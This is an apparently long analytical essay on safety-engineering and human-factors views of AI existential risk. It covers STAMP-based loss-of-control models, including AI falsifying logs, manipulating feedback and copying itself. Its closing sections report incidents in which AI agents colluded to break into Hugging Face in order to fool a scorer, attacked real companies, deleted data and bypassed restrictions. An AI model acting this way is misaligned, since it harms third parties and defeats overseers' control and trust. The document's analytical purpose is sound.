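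However, her criticism doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If careful estimates of extinction risk were as scattered as the results in those evaluations, and the highest were 10%, the lowest would be between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. That is still at least 100 times the crude limit that Price took from aviation. A confident estimate of practically no risk has the same weaknesses as Hubinger's estimate.

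Leveson adds that every accident she has seen had a probabilistic assessment showing that it could not happen. This suggests that such assessments tend to be too optimistic, but someone who studies accidents mostly sees the assessments that turned out wrong.

Doing without probabilities also makes it harder to set priorities. An Airbus Protect study in the 2025 workshop programme applied STPA to an aircraft-inspection drone and identified 327 loss scenarios. In a 2021 thesis on MIT's list, Dro Gregorian and Sam Yoo proposed ranking STPA's findings by how effectively designers can mitigate them, not by guesses about likelihood. AI takeover would rank high in that ranking because the loss is extreme and nobody has shown that the remedies work. But so would many other imaginable disasters, and Price's principle has the same problem.

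### Is AI a component or a system?

Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, has applied Leveson's work to AI most explicitly. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adapts seven of her lessons. He says a controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe it, and a model of it. He uses these conditions to explain a scandal in which Dutch authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The authorities had no model of what a false accusation would do to a family and no constraint to prevent one. Many families fell deeply into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

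Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI because existing methods examine training data and models in isolation. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, used the same reasoning to criticize the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of general-purpose AI by 96 experts. He argues that the report confuses safety with the reliability of a model's outputs, and points out that an unreliable component can be part of a safe system. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is still safe because pilots get updates and know how to respond to sudden changes.

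Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that many safety-critical uses need something simpler. If safety is a property of a whole system, nobody can certify a model as safe for every use, but some uses may still be safe. So his stronger conclusion also depends on his claims that more general software is more complex and that nobody understands how large models work inside. He mentions loss of control as one of the report's topics but doesn't assess how likely or serious it is, so someone who fears an AI takeover could accept nearly all of his argument.

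Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, drew a similar lesson from the STAMP workshop at MIT in March 2026. He argues that talk of "AI safety" treats AI as a system when it is only a component. He recommends building safe systems rather than waiting for AI to be safe.

At the same workshop, Negri (2026) gave an example of what this could mean in practice in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Negri, who heads a robotics safety center at Amazon, pointed out that classic safety standards assume engineers can fully specify a machine's behaviour in advance, and proposed a separate safety supervisor for AI-driven robots that operates while the robot runs.

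Snover's advice works best if the AI stays where its designers put it. A warehouse robot can't easily rewrite its supervisor or move to another building, but an agent with network access may be able to change its own permissions or copy itself to another computer. The designers would then no longer know the limits of the system they were trying to make safe. Designers also need to know roughly what a component might do before they can constrain it. Leveson wanted to keep AI out of nuclear command systems, rather than build a safer system around it, because of what engineers can't establish about the component.

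### Using STAMP to analyse loss of control

"Loss of control" means different things to safety engineers and AI researchers. In STAMP, every accident, including the one at Warsaw, involves a loss of control because the controls failed to enforce a safety constraint. The International AI Safety Report uses the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. So even if STAMP explains ordinary accidents, it may not be able to handle this irreversible kind.

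Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI*, tried to connect Leveson's methods with existential risk. They include human extinction among the losses an analysis can aim to prevent. In their model, people are the controller, and the AI is part of the process they control. They then ask how each part of this control loop could fail.

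| Part of the loop | Example of how people could lose control |
|---|---|
| People's decisions | They depend on the AI too much to shut it down, or relax the rules after a lucky period without accidents |
| People's process model | They believe the AI has the intended goal because it behaved well in tests |
| The AI | It obeys commands only when they don't interfere with its own goals |
| Feedback | The AI manipulates the information people receive |
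| Command channel | The AI manipulates the identity check and rejects a real operator as an impostor |

These entries treat AI takeover and bad management within the same framework. A company that depends on its AI too much to switch it off has lost some control even if the AI is harmless, and it would be much worse off if the AI turned out to be misaligned. The critics' concern with organisations is therefore compatible with the fear of takeover, and each problem can make the other more serious.

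Barrett and colleagues also consider an AI that disobeys a command because it recognises that obeying would create a hazard. The software at Warsaw refused a command under a rule of this kind, but it had the wrong information. An operator may not be able to tell right away whether an AI that refuses a command is correct, mistaken or misaligned. That is a good argument for ensuring that people can always stop it, although they will sometimes stop an AI that was right.

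The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Barrett and colleagues tried it on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to find bomb threats in chats. They found it easy to apply but didn't compare it with other methods. They left out groups of AI agents, AI that improves itself, and AI that acts as the controller, all of which could matter in a takeover. They call it an open question whether the framework applies to AI with general intelligence or superintelligence.

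*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on the forum LessWrong named after Leveson's book, starts from a larger control structure. Society oversees AI companies, company leaders oversee research and deployment, and those activities control the agent. The essay's author, who modelled loss of control for the British government's AI Security Institute in 2024, argues that AI is unusual because it can "act back" on every level above it.

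For example, an agent could hide its actions from the company by falsifying logs, or weaken a regulator through lobbying. Automated research could leave fewer employees to notice a problem and report it. Each setback would make the next more likely, so people might lose control gradually and still reach a point of no return. Leveson had warned in her book that safety standards can take years to change and may fall behind the technology. The essay doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and it also says AI could strengthen oversight, for instance by helping investigators trace what other AI systems have done.

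### Can STAMP represent an AI that works against its constraints?

STAMP covers sabotage as well as mistakes. In her 2019 paper, Leveson wrote that it makes no difference whether a process model is wrong by accident or because someone corrupted it. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. She says the worm made the controller register the centrifuges as spinning too slowly, so the controller sped them up. Analysts who took the worm apart found that it changed the speeds itself and replayed normal readings to the operators. In both accounts, false feedback hid the damage, and an AI agent that falsified its logs would hide damage in the same way. STAMP can also describe an AI that acts as a controller, such as the agent that deletes files, and breaks the constraints people have set for it.

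The model has always included people, who have interests of their own. Barrett and colleagues point out that analysts have applied STPA to organisations in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who are together far more capable than the executive. But they acknowledge that AI may differ from people in its speed and in how widely it can deceive. Employees also report one another and disagree about what they want, which a thousand copies of one AI model might not do.

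It is less certain that STPA could prevent such an AI from causing harm. Analysts make a system safer by finding dangerous scenarios and closing them off. Suppose a random fault is equally likely to cause any of 100 such scenarios. If the analysts close off 99 of them, accidents will fall by 99%. But an AI that searches for a way around its constraints may find the remaining one, in which case the analysts' work will only have delayed it.

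Security specialists already have this problem with human attackers. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) proposes combining war games with the security version of STPA. People playing the attacker may find scenarios that a checklist would miss, though they may not think of everything a more capable AI could try.

An AI could also change the control structure. If an agent copies itself to another company's computers, the original operator's pause button no longer pauses every copy, and the analysts' diagram is out of date. Analysts can include copying as a hazard in advance, but after it happens they may not know which controllers and processes to draw.

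Barrett and colleagues reasonably answer that when no control structure would work, the analysis can help designers realise this and conclude that they shouldn't build the system. Designers could reach that conclusion without calculating a probability of extinction, much as Leveson did when she ruled out AI in nuclear command. But they can't use STAMP to determine whether an AI will develop goals that conflict with its constraints.

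## Do safety and human-factors specialists agree with each other?

The specialists who have spoken publicly mostly agree that companies and armies are using AI before anyone has shown that it is safe. They disagree about whether more capable AI could threaten humanity as a whole. Some dismiss this threat or consider it a lower priority, while several human-factors researchers call it the most serious risk.

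### Unreliable AI in war

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, holds views close to Cummings's. She worked on nuclear, defence and aviation safety before joining OpenAI, where she helped with its first safety frameworks. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), she called the risks that AI companies discuss as safety issues "really hypothetical". She said safety engineers worry about the people who die when an aircraft or a nuclear plant fails. She also argues that talk of existential risk has helped the industry discard established safety thresholds, an argument made in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

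Khlaaf relies mainly on accuracy figures. She told PBS that the Maven targeting system was right as little as 30% of the time in some situations. She said the average accuracy for such models was as low as 50%, which she compared to flipping a coin. The US Air Force believed one of its targeting models was 90% accurate, but in practice it was 25% accurate. In a written statement, Khlaaf also gives 50% as a common accuracy for generative AI.

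Comparing 50% accuracy to a coin flip is fair only when two answers are equally likely. Someone guessing among ten kinds of vehicle would be right 10% of the time, so 50% would be much better than chance, though still far too low for choosing targets. The Air Force example is more informative because it shows how badly a test can overstate performance in the field. It also makes existential risk harder to dismiss, since tests in which an AI agent appears obedient could be just as misleading.

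In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf rejected talk of AI agents going rogue. AI "only does what we tell it to do", she said, and agents that had recently carried out cyberattacks were doing what companies had built and assigned them to do. She wants responsibility to stay with the designers. But she added that people may specify a task imprecisely, which is one way misalignment could arise. A misaligned agent doesn't need a will of its own, so Khlaaf could accept much of how the takeover scenario is supposed to work and still hold the designers responsible. She is closest to the critics who consider existential risk a lower priority than present harms, although her use of the word "hypothetical" leans towards denying the risk.

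The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, which has over 3,000 members, is also worried about AI in war. Its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) warns that the "push for untested, immature AI in defense operations" threatens troops and bystanders and weakens national defence. It doesn't mention extinction. It cites both Endsley and Cummings, and argues that AI invents facts, misreports its own actions and makes the people who oversee it worse at their jobs. The society posted the statement on 5 March and sided with Anthropic, which the US government had punished for refusing to let the military use its AI without constraints.

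HFES wants Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power and transport, unless it meets certain conditions. Supervisors must be able to see what the AI is doing and will do next. Human decision makers must have authority over it, and it must resist cyberattacks. Developers must also have tested whether it works in its actual setting, whether they can detect and correct unexpected behaviour, and whether the people monitoring it can catch its errors.

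Anyone who fears an AI takeover could support all of these conditions, but that doesn't mean the society shares the fear. In its October 2023 policy, summarised in HFES's *Advocacy and Public Policy*, the society called AI's effect on the people who interact with it a "critical and immediate concern". In its *Input for the US Action Plan to Advance America's AI Leadership* (2025), it told the government that successful adoption depends on users' trust. These positions are about priorities and don't show what the society thinks of existential risk.

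### Lesser hazards and weak assurance

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI, both specialists in dependable software, make a more detailed case for looking at ordinary hazards first. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), they observe that much discussion of AI concerns existential threats, and suggest that lesser but widespread hazards will arise as companies build AI into other systems.

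Some safety specialists think nobody understands neural networks well enough to certify them for critical uses. Testing can't make up for that when failures must be extremely rare, so they probably wouldn't accept HFES's tests alone as sufficient. They would surround the AI with simpler "guards" that engineers can check completely. A drone's guard might compare its position with a map and make it land if it leaves the permitted area, whatever the AI commands.

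Guarding an AI system becomes harder as the AI becomes more general. A guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the road, which may itself require AI. A guard for a chatbot that rewrites text can't determine whether the chatbot is helping a non-native speaker or a plagiarist. Bloomfield and Rushby consider guards infeasible for artificial general intelligence (AGI).

They still don't regard AGI as a great threat by itself, for two reasons. AGI would need to build and manipulate general models of the world, which they say language models lack, so true AGI is "not yet in sight". It would also need shared intentionality, the ability to win others over to an idea and form a team with common goals and coordinated plans. They argue that people dominate the planet through this kind of teamwork and could always act together to outwit an AGI that lacked it.

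Both reasons are open to doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby concede in their conclusion that AGI is possible in the near term. They also admit that the second argument depends on people being willing to act together, and give Germany in 1933 as an example of a society that thought it could exploit something dangerous and keep control. AI agents also may not need human-style teamwork, since a thousand copies of one agent may pursue the same goal without having to persuade each other. Researchers can test whether agents can form shared plans.

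Bloomfield and Rushby differ most from Cummings in what they ask of people who fear extinction. They call existential risks inadequately defined, and want detailed hazard analysis and step-by-step scenarios of how such risks would emerge. They also criticise AI companies for doing too little about the dangers those companies announce. Companies mostly rely on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, and Bloomfield and Rushby call this "woefully incommensurate" with the claimed seriousness of the risk. In one evaluation they cite, the best model failed 26% of the tests and the worst failed all. By contrast, assurance for the most critical aircraft software typically costs more than development.

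They even treat an AI with goals contrary to human interests as a hazard like any other, for which engineers should write safety requirements. They therefore agree partly with the critics who give existential risk a lower priority and partly with those who reframe it as a problem of engineering and management.

### Human control as a goal or a forecast

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who promotes "human-centred AI", sounds closer to outright denial. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) dismissed the idea that autonomous machines could meaningfully surpass or replace people in intelligence, creativity or responsibility. His claim is partly a forecast about machines and partly a view about who should be in charge. A machine can't take over moral responsibility just by becoming cleverer, but it could still outperform people at planning or hacking.

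He thinks human control takes deliberate effort. The Next Web (2022) quotes his prediction that a human-centred approach "will reduce the out-of-control technologies", and contrasts his view that automation and human control can coexist with the common belief that they exclude each other. A modern camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to shoot. But a camera doesn't resist being switched off, so the example can't show that the same arrangement would work with a misaligned agent.

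On Embedded's *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, the hosts asked Philip Koopman, the automated-vehicle expert who reconstructed the Cruise crash, whether the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, would happen in his lifetime. He said he had no opinion, then joked that he had just retired, so he was guessing not. His answer concerns timing and fits none of the four attitudes, though his frequent criticism of the industry makes him easy to mistake for a sceptic.

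Koopman studies what safety requires. On Embedded, he said that bug-free software can still be dangerous if its requirements are wrong, and recalled rental scooters that braked hard mid-ride. In a conference talk on *Embodied AI Safety*, he proposed treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together, instead of one total risk to minimise. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) similarly rejects "better than a human driver" as a sufficient standard. A robotaxi fleet might reduce deaths overall but kill more pedestrians, for instance, and pedestrians could reasonably object. These arguments also apply to AI agents, but they don't show what Koopman thinks about extinction.

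### Ten answers about AGI

*Managing the risks of artificial general intelligence* (Salmon, Baber and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement among human-factors researchers, but it is also the clearest evidence of disagreement within the field. Ten researchers, all of them co-authors, answered the same three questions about the main risks of AGI, the human-factors concepts that matter for it, and how the profession could help. Each wrote about 500 words independently. Paul Salmon, of the University of the Sunshine Coast in Australia, combined the answers, and the group made only minor changes.

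The answers vary more than the abstract suggests. It reports "broad agreement that AGI potentially poses an existential threat". The last column below shows whether the paper's summary of each person's answers lists an existential threat.

| Researcher | View of the risk | Existential threat listed? |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Baber | Alignment can't solve the problem, because it treats human values as quantities | Yes |
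| Catherine Burns | AGI may learn people's hatred and biases, so people are the real risk | No |
| Tony Carden | Catastrophe could come from diverging values or malicious use | Yes |
| Nancy Cooke | AGI isn't possible, and its risks would be like those of any other technology | No |
| Missy Cummings | People think AGI is here or close, and trust narrow AI too much | No |
| Peter Hancock | AGI will work to escape its limits and will probably succeed | Yes |
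| Scott McLean | Conflicting goals could have unintended consequences | No |
| Gemma Read | AGI might remove people as the cause of the world's problems, or leave them without purpose | Yes |
| Paul Salmon | AGI could cause a catastrophe while doing what its designers intended | Yes |
| Neville Stanton | The danger grows with AGI's intelligence and its connections to other systems | Yes |

Six of the ten researchers are listed as describing an existential threat, but two of them made weaker claims than that label suggests. Baber began with "if AGI presents existential risk" and spent his answer on why alignment would fail. Hancock called the imminent risk existential, at least for the independence of individual people, which is different from extinction. The other four clearly described a threat to humanity's future, while Cooke denied that AGI could exist at all. "Broad agreement" therefore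 overstates their agreement, though these researchers took the risk far more seriously than Cummings's other writing would lead a reader to expect from her field.

Cummings claims that arguments for existential risk presume AI functions as intended. Salmon agrees that catastrophe could follow from AI working as designed, but for him that is the reason to worry. McLean gives a milder example of an AGI that manages a road network and has to balance safety, efficiency, cost and the environment. It might simplify the problem by dropping one of these goals, and the roads could become more dangerous even though the software had made no calculation error.

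Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, has written about imposing limits on autonomous systems since at least 2017. He describes an "autonomy paradox", in which developers promise people more freedom, but machines gain freedom and people lose it. He thinks AGI would probably defeat attempts to restrain it, perhaps within attoseconds. That timescale can't be literally true, because light travels about the width of an atom in one attosecond and a computer needs hundreds of millions of attoseconds for a single processing step. His underlying worry, that a contest could be over before people noticed it, doesn't depend on the exact speed. But he offers no evidence that an AGI would try to escape its limits.

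### Cummings among the ten

Cummings wrote her answer in early 2023, and the paper appeared online on 28 May, two days before the extinction statement. She called discussions of AGI's risks important for "setting the stage" for a technology that may one day exist, but she was far more concerned that people thought AGI was already here or only a few years away. Her examples were Tesla drivers who climb into the back seat, and ChatGPT users who might trust it with a medical question because it once gave them good advice about a skin lotion.

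Her 2023 answer is milder in tone than her IEEE Spectrum essay from later that year or her Geneva paper of 2026. It also differs in substance in one respect, because in 2023 she accepted that AGI may one day exist, while in the Geneva paper she criticises arguments for existential risk for presuming that AI can reach general intelligence. If she still thinks AGI may one day exist, she can't be objecting to the presumption itself, only to treating AGI as close or certain. Her 2023 answer therefore supports reading her argument as a claim about present technology.

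Being a co-author doesn't show that she accepted claims of existential risk. She never mentions existential risk in her answer, the summary doesn't list it for her, and "broad agreement" allows for some disagreement. She did co-author a paper concluding that AGI's risks "should not be taken lightly", but co-authors often tolerate sentences they wouldn't have written, and she had already denied the takeover scenario in her 2021 interview. There is no good evidence here that she changed her mind in either direction.

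### Capability, timing and foresight

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations of what AI will be able to do. Cooke thinks AGI is impossible, Bloomfield and Rushby think it requires something language models lack, and Salmon expects "a new species" far more intelligent than people. McLean wrote that he had been sceptical about AGI until advanced chatbots led him to think it might be possible, though still a long way off.

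Stanton and Cummings both expected AGI to be some way off, but they drew nearly opposite conclusions about what to work on now. Stanton argued that human-factors specialists can do the most good now if designers have not yet settled what AGI will look like. Cummings would spend the same years on the systems people already use. Her priority makes sense if controls can be ready soon after AGI starts to look likely, but Stanton's makes more sense if controls take decades. Hancock doubts that slow-moving professional standards can keep up at all.

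Specialists disagree most deeply about whether an analysis of a system that doesn't exist counts as evidence. Khlaaf wants safety work to concentrate on how systems actually fail, while Salmon's group has spent years analysing hypothetical ones. *Putting the humanity into inhuman systems*, by Salmon, Carden and Hancock, considered how fifteen categories of human-factors method could help to manage the risks of Prometheus, a hypothetical AGI invented by the physicist Max Tegmark. It concluded that all fifteen could contribute, though some needed extending. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022) then used a method based on Work Domain Analysis to identify the risks of a future combat aircraft run by AGI.

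Work Domain Analysis maps a system's purpose, the values people judge it by, its functions and its equipment, and links these levels. For an AI-controlled combat aircraft, the purpose might be to destroy air defences, and one value might be sparing civilians. Analysts can then ask what would happen if the AI pursued the purpose and neglected the value. They don't need crash data to do this, and engineers regularly analyse ordinary aircraft before they are built.

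Unlike an ordinary aircraft, an imaginary AGI has no design to analyse. Any analysis depends on assumptions about how it would work, and nobody can yet compare the predicted failures with real ones. Unsurprisingly, specialists in human-factors methods also found a use for every category of those methods. UniSC's *Managing the risks posed by artificial general intelligence* describes the group's three-year, publicly funded project to design and test controls for AGI. One of the three categories of controls covers the surrounding system, including regulation, monitoring and maintenance.

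Even within this camp, researchers disagree about which methods would work. Salmon recommends Leveson's STAMP and STPA, among other methods. McLean doubts STAMP will suit advanced AI, because STAMP arranges controllers in a hierarchy and he expects future systems to be more like networks. Burns thinks established ideas about dividing work between people and machines will remain relevant. Read, however, expects many traditional concepts to become redundant because people probably won't be able to monitor a superintelligent system directly.

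But waiting for real failures has its own weakness, which Koopman illustrates with an example that Bloomfield and Rushby report. In it, two hypothetical systems each have a serious failure once in every million uses.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hidden faults | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each causes a failure | Once in 100 million uses | Once in 100 billion uses |
| Faults seen after a billion uses | Practically all | About 1% |

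If engineers repair every fault they have seen, System A becomes almost free of serious failures, but System B's failure rate falls by only about 1% because 99,000 of its faults have yet to appear. Past failures would give engineers a very incomplete picture of System B, so they would also need to anticipate failures that haven't happened yet. The example doesn't show that AI resembles System B, or that any of the hidden faults could lead to a takeover.

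Critics who focus on present harms also go beyond their data, though applying results from trained pilots to untrained chatbot users is a much smaller leap than applying them to AGI. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that nearly a billion people now use generative AI in conditions that automation research has not covered. They call it an open question whether the effects found in earlier automation will persist, intensify or change.

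Bloomfield and Rushby take an uneasy middle position. They say the hazards of true AGI cannot be identified because its technology and timing are unknowable, yet they criticise others for not analysing existential risks in enough detail. Their demand for detail is more reasonable for dangers closer to existing technology, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. They consider speculation about AGI sensible and suggest science fiction as a suitable place for it.

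### What the professions think as a whole

There is no known survey of human-factors or system-safety specialists on existential risk from AI. *Navigating uncharted waters* (Yovanoff, Hayna and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing, a poll of the audience at a panel on AI in human-factors work in New York in March 2026. Audience members rated how willing they were to use AI in their own work from 1 to 5, which doesn't measure whether they feared an AI takeover.

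The profession's debate about its own future doesn't answer the question either, because enthusiasm for AI as a tool is compatible with any of the four attitudes to existential risk. De Winter and Eisma (2025) say in the title of *Ergonomics and human factors* that the discipline is "still fading" and needs to embrace the AI revolution. Many of the colleagues who commented on their argument defended the discipline's value.

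Even a long list of prominent names can't measure opinion across the profession. Journalists tend to interview people with strong views, and Salmon's ten were researchers already working on AI safety, who may worry about AGI more than their colleagues do. Even if Salmon had drawn them at random from the whole profession, a result of six out of ten would have a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%, which is too wide to show what most of the profession thinks.

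## Have AI agents since 2025 confirmed or undermined the scepticism?

The scepticism depends on three claims that recent evidence can test: AI can't plan or reason well enough for a takeover, it will stay unreliable, and it won't act against its operators' wishes. Cummings doubts AI's reasoning and reliability. Khlaaf comes closest to making the third claim when she says that AI only does what people tell it to do. By late 2026, most of Cummings's evidence about planning was out of date. Hallucination was still a serious problem, and AI agents had repeatedly broken their operators' restrictions.

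### Planning and reasoning

In her weapons paper, Cummings cites research in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned successfully without significant human help in roughly 12% of attempts. In another experiment it planned a route across a grid correctly 10.3% of the time, and 14.7% when the researchers tried to make it visualise the grid. On complex eye diagnoses its average accuracy was between 43.1% and 67.6%, and trainees did far better.

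Cummings still relied on evidence from GPT-4 in her Geneva paper of February 2026, where she wrote that generative AI can't reliably complete mathematical problems. She also appears to give 53% as GPT-4's best score in spatial reasoning, but in the earlier paper 53.3% is the top score among image generators such as DALL-E.

Eight months later, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

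The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, which is lower than GPT-4's 12% for planning. But comparing the two rates means little without accounting for difficulty, because these were research problems and GPT-4 was tested on exercises.

Mathematics is a favourable case for AI because the rules are fixed and a computer can often check the result. Cummings worries most about judgment when facts are missing, as with the sign outside the Iraqi milk factory, and proving a theorem doesn't test that. She also limited many of her claims to generative AI "on its own", whereas an agent can run code, look things up and correct itself.

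Software work is closer to what Cummings had in mind. The strongest models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the Anthropic incidents described below, agents worked for between 10 and 34 hours at a stretch on systems they had never seen. One of them needed an account on a public website, and when its first way of getting one failed, it found another. At least for software, these agents met Cummings's definition of knowledge-based reasoning, the third of her four levels, but this does not show that a drone could do the same over a battlefield.

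In her paper, Cummings anticipated the reply that AI systems would reason correctly once they could draw on the intelligence of other AI systems, and she called such assumptions dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, supports both views. Investigators judged that the agents involved achieved things together that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. But the agents also interfered with each other. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

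### How often do models still make things up?

Cummings cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% for legal questions, along with the 33% to 79% that OpenAI reported for its newest models at the time. A system given documents to consult still hallucinated in 27.6% of news summaries.

At first sight nothing has changed. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported a "hallucination rate" of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). But this rate measures something else. The firm asks a model factual questions and sets aside those it answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. If a is the share of questions a model gets right and h is its hallucination rate, the share of all its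 answers that are false is:

h × (1 − a)

Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 18 wrong and declines the other 12. Its hallucination rate is 18 out of the 30 it did not answer correctly, or 60%. A second model answers 40 correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 36, so its rate is 40%. The second model has the lower rate but gave more wrong answers. The 58% in the legal study was a share of all the questions, so it should not be compared with Astra's 59%.

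The rate helps show whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge, and it varies widely among the best models. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The firm ran the models at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Developers seem to have considerable control over how readily a model guesses, much as engineers choose how confident a self-driving car must be before it brakes. A model that declines to answer more often will sometimes withhold a correct answer.

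Cummings's warning about weapons still holds. She asked for hallucinations to be predictable, and a commander can't use an average rate, however low, to predict whether the next answer will be false. Her broader suggestion that all generative AI hallucinates at unacceptable rates has become harder to defend, because whether the rate is acceptable depends on the model and the use.

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also encountered unreliable AI. They had more text than people could read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. One copy missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The investigators thought that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Yet other copies of the same model had taken part in the break-in, so being unreliable at analysis had not made the model harmless.

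### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until 2026, much of the evidence that AI would defy its operators came from scenarios researchers had invented. Anthropic had found models using blackmail and corporate espionage in such tests. In July, The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a safety problem after a fictional version of the company's chief executive told it to stop. The Bureau noted that constructed scenarios raise doubts about what the findings can prove. A sceptic could fairly argue that the model was responding to a story written to provoke it.

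The Hugging Face break-in was real, and OpenAI had not staged it. The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

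In early July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was instructed to break into a practice program only through one specified flaw. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, so many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some discovered that they could leave one another messages in a shared system. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

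METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to check how they had got their answers. They had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of setting up their message board. OpenAI's first reports had given the impression that the agents wanted to steal the answers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* shows.

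OpenAI was not using any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. Their break-in at another company was unnecessary. Their assumption had some basis, because the test's published code does include the check, as one LessWrong reader pointed out in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But the case is hard for anyone who treats incompetence and danger as alternatives, because the agents badly misunderstood their situation and were capable enough to do damage as a result.

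They also recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined in. In their written reasoning, they cited the information's value to the group and helping their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to run an experiment for the others. At least one agent refused, calling the attack malicious.

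### What Anthropic disclosed

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents, all in hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The agents were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

| Model | What it did | How it treated the target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this in depth |
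| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company in four separate runs, copying user data and deleting records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security firm's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real |
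| Internal research model | Broke into third parties' accounts | Took the internet for a replica, then stopped when it realised its mistake |

In July Anthropic said the first three incidents it found were closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed its targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

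The company had tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run with altered evidence. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, stronger hints that the systems were real should have stopped it. The hints made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed each piece of evidence on its own to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and was willing to risk harm to finish its task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, went ahead far less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour looks more like the result of a mistaken assumption.

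In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two later models still did so in about 30%. The models correctly said that the tests were simulations, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

It is hard to say how common such behaviour is overall. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but most of those agents had no chance to attack an outside system. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, provide a better indication. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). This rate is for one model doing hacking exercises without its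 usual safeguards.

The cases disclosed in October were milder but closer to everyday work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data and on its own web tool, and using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

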